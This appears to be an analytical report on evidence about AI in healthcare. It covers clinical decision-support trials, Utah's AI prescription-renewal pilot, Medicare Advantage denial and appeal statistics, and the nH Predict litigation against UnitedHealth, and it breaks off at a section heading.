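Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda. Penda randomly chose half of its clinicians to see alerts from a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 49% of visits had a treatment error with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

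Penda had to do a lot of work to get this result from the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as those who could not, and treatment errors hardly fell. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to 20%. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning. Their visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

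Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed, and its reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without alerts. The tool was running silently for comparison and had produced several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, and the tool had recommended giving oxygen. That clinician was supposed to see the alerts, but they did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

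OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The raters judged written notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. Pairs of raters agreed only fairly well on whether a visit contained an error.

The fewer errors in the AI group did not clearly lead to healthier patients. At a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' own reports are also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

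*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same tool at 16 Penda clinics. Among 9,347 patients, the rate of treatment failure within 14 days was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the tool was estimated to reduce failures by about five per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

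The two results are compatible. If raters find errors in about half of treatment plans and only 2% of patients have a treatment failure, most of those errors do no visible harm within two weeks. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician prescribes. In terms of the cost formula, the tool lowered the error rate p, but the lasting loss L from a typical error was small. Detecting differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

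Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinicians' choice to follow it or not was unjustified 72% of the time.

Making the red alert a hard block would have made clinicians act on much good advice that they ignored, but in about 42 of the 1,000 cases it would also have pushed them towards something unsafe or inappropriate. Letting the software treat patients alone would carry the same risk, with no clinician to refuse. Penda's results are evidence for an automated check on a human decision, but provide little evidence about what would happen if the software made the decision.

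### Simulated patients

Microsoft has tested a system, MAI-DxO, that reaches its own diagnosis. In a study it published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

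Such a large difference is strong evidence that the system can diagnose well from the information it requests. This matters for the argument about stops, because a doctor who is right less often than the software may add errors by overruling it. But the comparison only tested diagnosis, and a hospital also has to enter the right information and give the right treatment.

In a simulation, the system can get an answer whenever it asks a question. At Penda, some alerts could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left. Some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient for medicine, so the advice arrived too late. These problems would limit even a perfect diagnostician. Published cases also have a known answer, and journals choose them because they are unusual. Most clinic patients have something common or nothing serious, and a system that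 looks for rare diseases in them could cause harm through unnecessary tests. A wrong diagnosis can't hurt a simulated patient, so the accuracy figure counts a harmless mistake the same as one that would be fatal.

The sepsis model is far simpler than MAI-DxO, but it shows how much can change between development and use. A hospital could test whether MAI-DxO has the same problem by running it silently alongside doctors, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did with Epic's model, and comparing its diagnoses and the doctors' with what later happened to the patients.

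### Removing the doctor in stages in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026 by starting a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for drugs that patients already take. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes higher-risk ones such as opioid painkillers. The rules required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions, so an injured patient has an insured party to claim against.

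Renewals are a sensible place to start because the patient has usually tolerated the drug, and a slow renewal can harm a patient who runs out. But a renewal can be wrong, for example if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated or another doctor has prescribed something that interacts with the drug.

The staged design avoids HMRC's mistake of dropping a check during expansion without measuring the effect. But 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Over 100,000 renewals, that would be 1,200 serious errors. If the reviewing doctors catch only half the errors, the rate could be about 2.4%.

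Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the figure would count a doctor and the program as agreeing even if both missed the same drug interaction. To learn whether the system is safe without a doctor, Utah would need to keep checking a random sample of renewals after the first 250 and track what happens to the patients.

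## What denial and appeal statistics show about health insurance

Statistics on insurance denials rarely come from random samples like the one Utah would need. Most come from appeals, which patients and doctors choose to bring. The figures also combine requests that insurers decide by fixed rules, with the help of machine learning, or by hand.

### What happens after a denial

Suppose a Medicare Advantage patient is in hospital with a broken hip, and her doctor asks the plan to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. Since January 2026, the plan has had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. It must also give specific reasons for a refusal, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. The plan may refuse the request entirely or approve only part of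 it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. KFF counts both as denials, and 73% of the denials in 2024 were complete refusals.

Few patients can easily pay for the stay themselves. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023. The woman can accept a different treatment or appeal. If the plan upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer.

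Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing-facility care waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, an advocacy group's summary of federal data. Patients probably spend that time in a hospital bed. Many plans charge members for each day in hospital, so the wait can increase a patient's bill. It also exposes patients to hospital infections, keeps other people out of those beds, and delays rehabilitation even for those who win their appeals.

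A patient who wins an appeal may still lose coverage, because a plan can approve the admission and later send a notice that ends its coverage. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many patients had successfully appealed such a notice and then received another.

### The newest figures

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, compared with 6.4% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2022. The share of denials that patients or doctors appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5%. Since 2026, rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, have also required insurers in several federal programmes to publish their own percentages for the previous year. KFF collected the largest insurers' 2025 figures, which cover Medicare Advantage, privately managed Medicaid (public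 insurance for people on low incomes) and the policies people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

| 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Managed Medicaid | HealthCare.gov policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Overturn rate for standard requests | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median wait, standard request | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |

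The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 are not directly comparable. The 2024 figure is a share of all requests, while KFF calculated the 2025 figure by averaging insurers' denial rates, weighted by membership. Insurers that receive few requests per member tend to deny a larger share of them, so this method gives a higher average. Part of the rise may be real, since UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of all requests in 2024 and 17% of standard requests in 2025.

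Denial rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene issued about 36. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for care that it nearly always approves, which adds work for doctors without helping patients.

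### How many denials could be wrong

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and o the overturn rate. Suppose for now that every appeal reaches the right answer. The share of all denials that were wrong must then lie between

a × o and a × o + (1 − a)

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and 80.7% of those were overturned, so between 9.3% and 97.8% of all denials were wrong. That is between about 380,000 and 4 million requests. The lower limit applies if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and the upper limit if all of those denials were wrong. The gap between the limits always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 88.5 percentage points, so a higher overturn rate raises both limits without narrowing the range.

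The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has published figures on requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the two sets of figures together. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

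| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Possible share of denials that were wrong | Denials overturned per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 21 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 84 |

The 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities stands out, but the lower limits for the three types are close together. Requests for long-term care hospitals were about four times as likely as requests for nursing facilities to end in an overturned denial, because insurers denied a much larger share of them and patients appealed those denials more often.

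The limits are reliable only if appeals correctly identify wrong denials. If half of the reversals in 2024 happened only because the first request lacked documents, the lower limit would fall from 9.3% to 4.6%. KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their star rating, the government's quality score, which gets worse if they lose before the independent reviewer. But some denials upheld on appeal may be wrong.

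People who appeal do not necessarily have stronger cases. They may just have a determined relative or a hospital with staff to do the paperwork. If so, many of the people who did not appeal could also have won.

### The claim that an algorithm was wrong 90% of the time

Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, a program that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The claim could be true, but that share can't establish the error rate among all denials. If patients appealed 11.5% of denials, a 90% overturn rate would mean that between 10% and 99% of all denials were wrong. If they appealed only one in 500, the range would be 0.2% to almost 100%.

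An error rate counts approvals as well as denials, so even if 90% of nH Predict's denials were wrong, its overall error rate would not have been 90%. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, also works for other insurers. In June 2024 it processed half of the nursing-facility requests that HHS OIG examined and denied 14% of those it processed. If all of those denials had been wrong and all of its approvals right, its error rate would have been 14%.

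Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. This is close to the alleged figure, but it covers denials of admission to a facility, while the allegation is about the length of a stay. UnitedHealthcare told Senate investigators that nH Predict did not decide admissions, although press reports say it influenced them. A wrong denial may also come from a human reviewer or a strict coverage rule, and the overturn rate does not separate these causes.

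The comparison between reviewers gives better grounds for concern. Insurers that handled nursing-facility requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. But naviHealth may have received different kinds of patients, and denial rates varied widely by type of patient. Overall, the insurers denied 40% of requests for this care from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

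### Judging a random sample of denials

Reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids the selection problem. HHS OIG did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 denials of prior authorisation and 250 denials of payment for care already given from those that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It then removed 70 cases that did not belong in the study, such as requests for extra benefits that traditional Medicare does not cover.

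Experts in medical billing checked each case against the rules the insurer cited. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the care was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and decided it together.

An estimated 13% of the prior authorisation denials met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 of the 12,273 denials that week. For refusals to pay, the figure was 18%. With a sample this small, the 13% could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction. The physicians also saw only the records that insurers supplied.

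Some of these denials may have been lawful at the time. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, but its guidance did not make clear whether insurers could add their own. Since the 2024 plan year, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where they exist, so the 13% figure covers denials made under older rules.

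Combining this result with the 2019 appeal figures gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers overturned at least 6% of all denials. If all of those denials were wrong, they account for a little under half of the 13%. The remaining errors, about 7% of all denials, were then among the 92.5% that nobody appealed, which means about 8% of unappealed denials were wrong. On these assumptions, the overturn rate was about six times the error rate, and appeals missed more than half of the wrong denials. The estimate is crude because the two sources cover different insurers and periods.

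For its 2026 reports, the inspector general's office used newer data but did not judge individual cases again. According to Healthcare Dive, the investigators acknowledged that they could not tell from their data which denials were inappropriate.

### Denials after hospital care as automation grew

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, looks for signs that automation increased denials. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. From 2019 to 2022, while UnitedHealthcare was introducing several automated tools, its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, or from about 22,000 denials a year to about 74,500. Its denial rate for all care barely changed.

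One tool was a scoring model that determined which requests the system could approve automatically and which staff had to review. The score was based partly on a service's past denial rate and the savings from automating approval. According to minutes from April 2021, early tests produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The company attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The minutes are the most direct evidence in the investigation that a tool raised denials, but they do not show whether the additional denials were correct.

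The rise over time is weaker evidence, as the three companies' denial rates for skilled nursing facilities show.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, before it moved this work to naviHealth in 2021. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017 and denied a smaller share in 2022 than in 2019. CVS was also developing predictive tools, and its rate stayed almost level. Humana's figures are hard to explain if naviHealth's software alone drove up denials. The software may have raised denials only in combination with UnitedHealthcare's policies, or the company may have become stricter and bought software at the same time.

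Staff instructions can change denial rates too. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. The rise was partly an effect of the pandemic, when Humana relaxed some requirements, and the increase from 2019 was only about 7%. The investigators found no clear evidence of how far Humana had automated its denials.

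The documents provide stronger evidence of motive. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. When it tested a predictive model designed to maximise approvals, the model approved too many cases the company wanted to deny. CVS later shelved a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". An insurer with these incentives has reason to choose software or settings that produce more denials.

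In their July 2026 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that the problem had persisted or grown worse. They noted that UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of nursing-facility requests in June 2024, up from 12.6% in 2022. That increase is very small, and the 66% denial rate they cited for inpatient rehabilitation is below the 71.4% that Senate investigators had found for 2022. One month of data is limited evidence, but the steep rise seems to have ended by mid-2024, with denials still far above their 2019 level.

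An insurer could isolate the effect of software by giving a tool to randomly chosen reviewers, as Penda did with clinicians in Nairobi, and having independent physicians judge a sample of decisions made with and without it.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys can cover practices that the official statistics leave out, but the people answering often have a stake in the result. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations letter cites a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), in which most respondents believed that predictive technology had increased denials or would do so. The AMA lobbies for physicians, who lose income when insurers refuse to pay for care. Physicians see the refusals but usually can't see how the insurer reached them. The survey result also includes expectations about the future, which don't measure whether denials have increased.

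In a KFF poll from July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed needed care in the past two years. The poll does not show whether software played any part in those delays.

In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to report the number of requests and denials for each type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for many services within insurers' networks, including physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. Some of these services had the most requests and high approval rates.

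A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI and similar technology. CMS has proposed that insurers publish counts as well as percentages. With the number of appeals, anyone could calculate limits on each insurer's error rate, which the 2025 figures don't allow.

### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers argue that automation mainly speeds up approvals. The median Medicare Advantage request took about a day in 2025, when the legal limit was 14 days, and KFF thinks technology probably explains part of this speed. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest requests took. A UnitedHealthcare tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant records saved six to ten minutes per request.

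Industry groups also dispute what the denial figures mean. AHIP, the main insurers' association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from mistakes in doctors' paperwork and that care after a hospital stay varies widely in cost and quality. The Better Medicare Alliance said that insurers had dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisations in Medicare Advantage since 2024. These groups have as strong an interest in the dispute as the AMA. The inspector general's review also found a paperwork problem, but one caused by insurers, which asked for documents they already had.

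Good evidence shows that wrong denials predate the newer software. Insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016, according to an earlier HHS OIG report. In the 2019 sample, HHS OIG traced many wrongful denials to coverage criteria and to staff who overlooked a document. Many errors would therefore remain even if people replaced every program.

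Ordinary claims software did add errors in which a single fault could affect many claims. One insurer had programmed its system incorrectly, so instead of sending certain claims to staff, it picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist. The insurer found the mistake only after the inspector general asked about a single $108 claim, and said that the same fault might have affected 163 others. The fault was in a routing rule, and there was no sign of machine learning.

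All three companies told the Senate investigators that their automated systems could approve requests but that only people could issue a final denial. If so, a higher denial rate among the cases that people review may be harmless. Suppose staff review 1,000 requests and deny 80, or 8%. If a program then approves 600 easy requests and staff deny the same 80 among the remaining 400, the staff denial rate rises to 20%, although no patient is worse off.

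A program that can only approve requests can still lead to more denials if reviewers treat a lack of approval as a reason to deny. CVS reviewers could see the output of its predictive tools, though the company said it did not direct them to consult that output. The investigators also cite press reports that UnitedHealth pressed its staff to keep to the algorithm's predictions. Under such pressure, having a person sign each denial provides little protection.

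### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation

In traditional Medicare, no insurer profits from a refusal, and few services require prior authorisation. The programme completed about two reviews for every 100 people covered in the 2024 fiscal year. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The trial requires approval for additional services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for pain, and tests AI and other technology for reviewing the requests. According to KFF, CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste.

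An earlier trial that required approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. The government then extended it to the whole country. That result supports requiring approval for a service prone to overuse, but it provides no evidence about AI.

A company that runs such reviews for the government gains from each denial if it keeps a share of the spending it prevents, much as a Medicare Advantage insurer does. A flat fee per review avoids this. Penalties for denials that a later audit finds wrong could partly offset the incentive to deny, if the audit includes cases that nobody appealed.

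WISeR also introduces the approval requirement and the AI together, so comparing the six states with the rest of the country would measure their combined effect. To isolate the AI's effect, CMS could send a random share of the requests to human reviewers working without it. Appeals alone would show little about how many denials are wrong. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so the share of wrong denials could have been anywhere from 1.8% to 95.4%.

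## What lawsuits over automated claim denials have established

Lawsuits can show how an insurer reached a denial, which appeal statistics do not, because a court can order the insurer to hand over its records. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over software involved in denials. All three companies were still defending the suits in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry. No court has yet found that any of the three broke the law or a contract.

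The rulings so far mostly decide which claims may go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy. A ruling that lets a claim go ahead is therefore not evidence that the insurer did what the plaintiffs allege.

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a naviHealth program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The Humana plaintiffs allege that the program compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). Potter says the program's database covers about six million patients. Estimating from past cases is closer to machine learning than to applying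 a fixed rule, but outsiders cannot check how the program calculates its estimates.

Suppose a woman with a broken hip enters a nursing facility, and nH Predict estimates that she will need 17 days there. A naviHealth care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows her progress and helps plan her discharge. The coordinator can approve more days or pass the case to a medical director, who is a physician. If the director refuses further coverage, she can leave, pay for the stay herself or appeal.

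The two sides disagree about how much the 17 days determine what happens next. UnitedHealth gives its account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

| Point in dispute | UnitedHealth's account | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | Helps patients and staff plan care | Sets the amount of care the insurer will cover |
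| The care coordinator | Can approve care but cannot deny it | Must keep to the estimate or risk dismissal |
| The medical director | Reviews each possible denial individually | Is replaced by the software |
| A patient who wins an appeal | Denies issuing repeated denials | Soon receives another denial |

UnitedHealth seems to have changed its position on whether nH Predict was used. In July 2024 it denied any use of the program, although it may have meant only that it did not use the program to decide coverage. By February 2026 it accepted that naviHealth's coordinators used nH Predict but disputed what they used it for.

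The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter. UnitedHealth admits that his records show the fractures, that he appealed, and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it does not admit that an algorithm ended his coverage.

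Potter also repeats a report by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimated days. For a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours, so the target probably applied to an average over many patients. In that case, coordinators could let one patient stay longer than estimated, but they would have to end other stays early. UnitedHealth denies that staff had to follow the program.

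### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and says doctors make every adverse decision about medical need. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, partly on applying Medicare's criteria. After the first ruling in the case, the company called the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

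The company also argues that Medicare Advantage is supposed to control costs. Congress created it partly for that purpose, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allows insurers to review whether care is necessary. Medicare covers a nursing-facility stay only if the patient needs daily skilled care that she cannot practically get elsewhere. If the woman with the broken hip could have her therapy at home, the insurer can properly stop covering her stay, even if she and her doctor want her to remain there.

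If the records show that a physician examined each case before a denial, the plaintiffs' main allegation fails. A rule that only doctors may deny coverage is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the doctors decide. UnitedHealth says the doctors see the cases that coordinators refer to them. If coordinators refer patients who have passed the estimated date for that reason, the estimate affects who is at risk of a denial, whatever the doctor does afterwards.

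### Why the judge waived the appeals requirement

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, bringing seven claims under state law. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss them all, arguing first that the plaintiffs had not completed Medicare's appeals process, which people normally must do before suing over benefits.

The appeals process for these denials has four levels. An independent organisation reviews the denial and, if the patient asks, reconsiders its own decision. The patient can then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed the process.

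In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that the requirement applied because all the claims arose from denied benefits. He then waived it because patients who had to choose between paying and going without care could suffer injuries that a later payment would not repair, and because the complaint described patients who had got worse or died.

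The judge also found that appealing was futile if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. They say that UnitedHealthcare issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the last level of appeal. If so, almost nobody could finish the process and reach a court. UnitedHealth denies both practices, and the judge did not decide whether they had happened.

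### Which claims survived

The court dismissed most of the case on UnitedHealth's second argument, which was preemption. The Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that Medicare's own standards already cover, except state laws on licensing and solvency. The court in the Humana case applied the same test six months later and reached a partly different result.

| Claim | UnitedHealth, February 2025 | Humana, August 2025 |
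|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Survived |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Survived | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping money unfairly) | Dismissed | Survived |
| Fraud | Not brought | Survived |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Claims based on state statutes | Dismissed | Dismissed |

The two surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on a statement in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" members receive. The documents did not mention AI. The court can decide these claims by comparing what the insurer promised with what it did, without interpreting Medicare's standards, so the Medicare Act does not override the claims.

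Tunheim dismissed the bad-faith claim because it would have required the court to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, and Medicare already regulates how insurers make coverage decisions. He dismissed the claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes for much the same reason. He later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the insurance documents.

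### Liability for a promise, whatever the accuracy

The surviving claims depend on whether clinicians made the decisions, as the insurer promised, and not on whether nH Predict is accurate. The insurer would break that promise if a program decided every case without a doctor, even if the program was right 99% of the time. If a doctor used independent judgement in each case, the insurer would have kept its promise, even if the program and the doctor were both often wrong.

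An insurer can therefore reduce its legal exposure without improving its decisions. It can tell future members that software helps to decide claims, or it can drop the promise that clinicians decide them. Either change would make a legal claim like the one in Lokken much harder to bring, though the insurer would still be bound by Medicare's rules. The insurer could instead keep the promise by giving doctors enough time and freedom to decide, but that would cost more.

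Much may depend on what it means to "make" a decision. A doctor who signs whatever the estimate implies formally makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as the decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders formally made the decision. The Minnesota court has not yet said how much a physician must do to count as making the decision.

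Federal law blocked most of the claims that would have tested the quality of the denials. A patient whose health got worse after a wrongful denial can still appeal through Medicare, but an appeal can only restore the coverage.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

After the ruling, UnitedHealth proposed that the parties first exchange evidence only on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. It would then have asked the court to decide those cases without a trial. The court rejected this plan, and the plaintiffs requested a much wider range of documents. On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) granted much of their request.

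| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
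| Expected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Its AI review board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The company must also identify the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 potential class members, according to the law firm commentary *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, from ArentFox Schiff. The records on pay and discipline may be the most useful, because they could show whether staff who departed from the estimate were disciplined or paid less for it.

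The promise about clinicians explains both columns of the table. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects the broad access to the question of whether the insurer kept that promise. The court thought the source code was irrelevant for the same reason. The plaintiffs could therefore win at trial without anyone establishing how often nH Predict is wrong. ArentFox Schiff also expects the documents not to be made public, so researchers may learn only what the parties quote in open court.

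UnitedHealth wanted to exclude records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court ordered the company to produce them because a change in practice after that date could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. It cited a finding by US Senate investigators that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. That increase is enough to justify a request for documents, but Humana's figures make it weak proof that naviHealth was the cause.

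UnitedHealth's account of the dates makes the comparison somewhat more damaging. The Senate investigators put the handover to naviHealth in 2021, when nursing-facility denials were already rising. But the company now says naviHealth began some post-acute reviews for its plans in July 2019, so the 2020 rise came after naviHealth had started work. The company has not said that nH Predict was used to decide admissions.

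### How much a broken promise is worth

By the summer of 2026, the parties were arguing about damages. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their insurance, because a plan that uses nH Predict to deny claims is worth less than the plan they thought they had bought. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) calls the difference a "price premium". Alternatively, the plaintiffs seek compensation for the harm the breaches caused.

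Damages could be far larger if they are measured by the cost of denied care rather than by overpaid premiums. Suppose a promise of human decisions is worth $5 a month and 50,000 members with denials had each been insured for three years. Each would have overpaid by $180, for a total of $9 million. If each instead recovered the cost of a $16,000 nursing stay, the total would be $800 million. Loss measured by the premium is easier to calculate for a whole class, but the insurer would pay little for the most serious denials. A member whose plan charged no premium of its own might also have trouble showing any overpayment.

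In August UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. Under it, courts generally refuse damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage premiums are calculated partly from detailed bids that insurers submit to CMS. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about their theory for years, and cited an earlier Minnesota insurance case in which the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had not disclosed to the regulator.

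The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add the new defence on 1 September, without deciding whether it is correct (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later. If the defence succeeds, the premium theory may fail, and the plaintiffs would need to prove losses from particular denials. Those losses differ from patient to patient, which would make a class action harder to run.

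The court has not yet decided whether the case can be a class action. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At the September hearing, she gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and told the parties to propose new dates for other steps, so the trial may be later. Three plaintiffs who were suing in their own names at the time of the February 2025 ruling have since been replaced by their estates.

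### The suit against Humana

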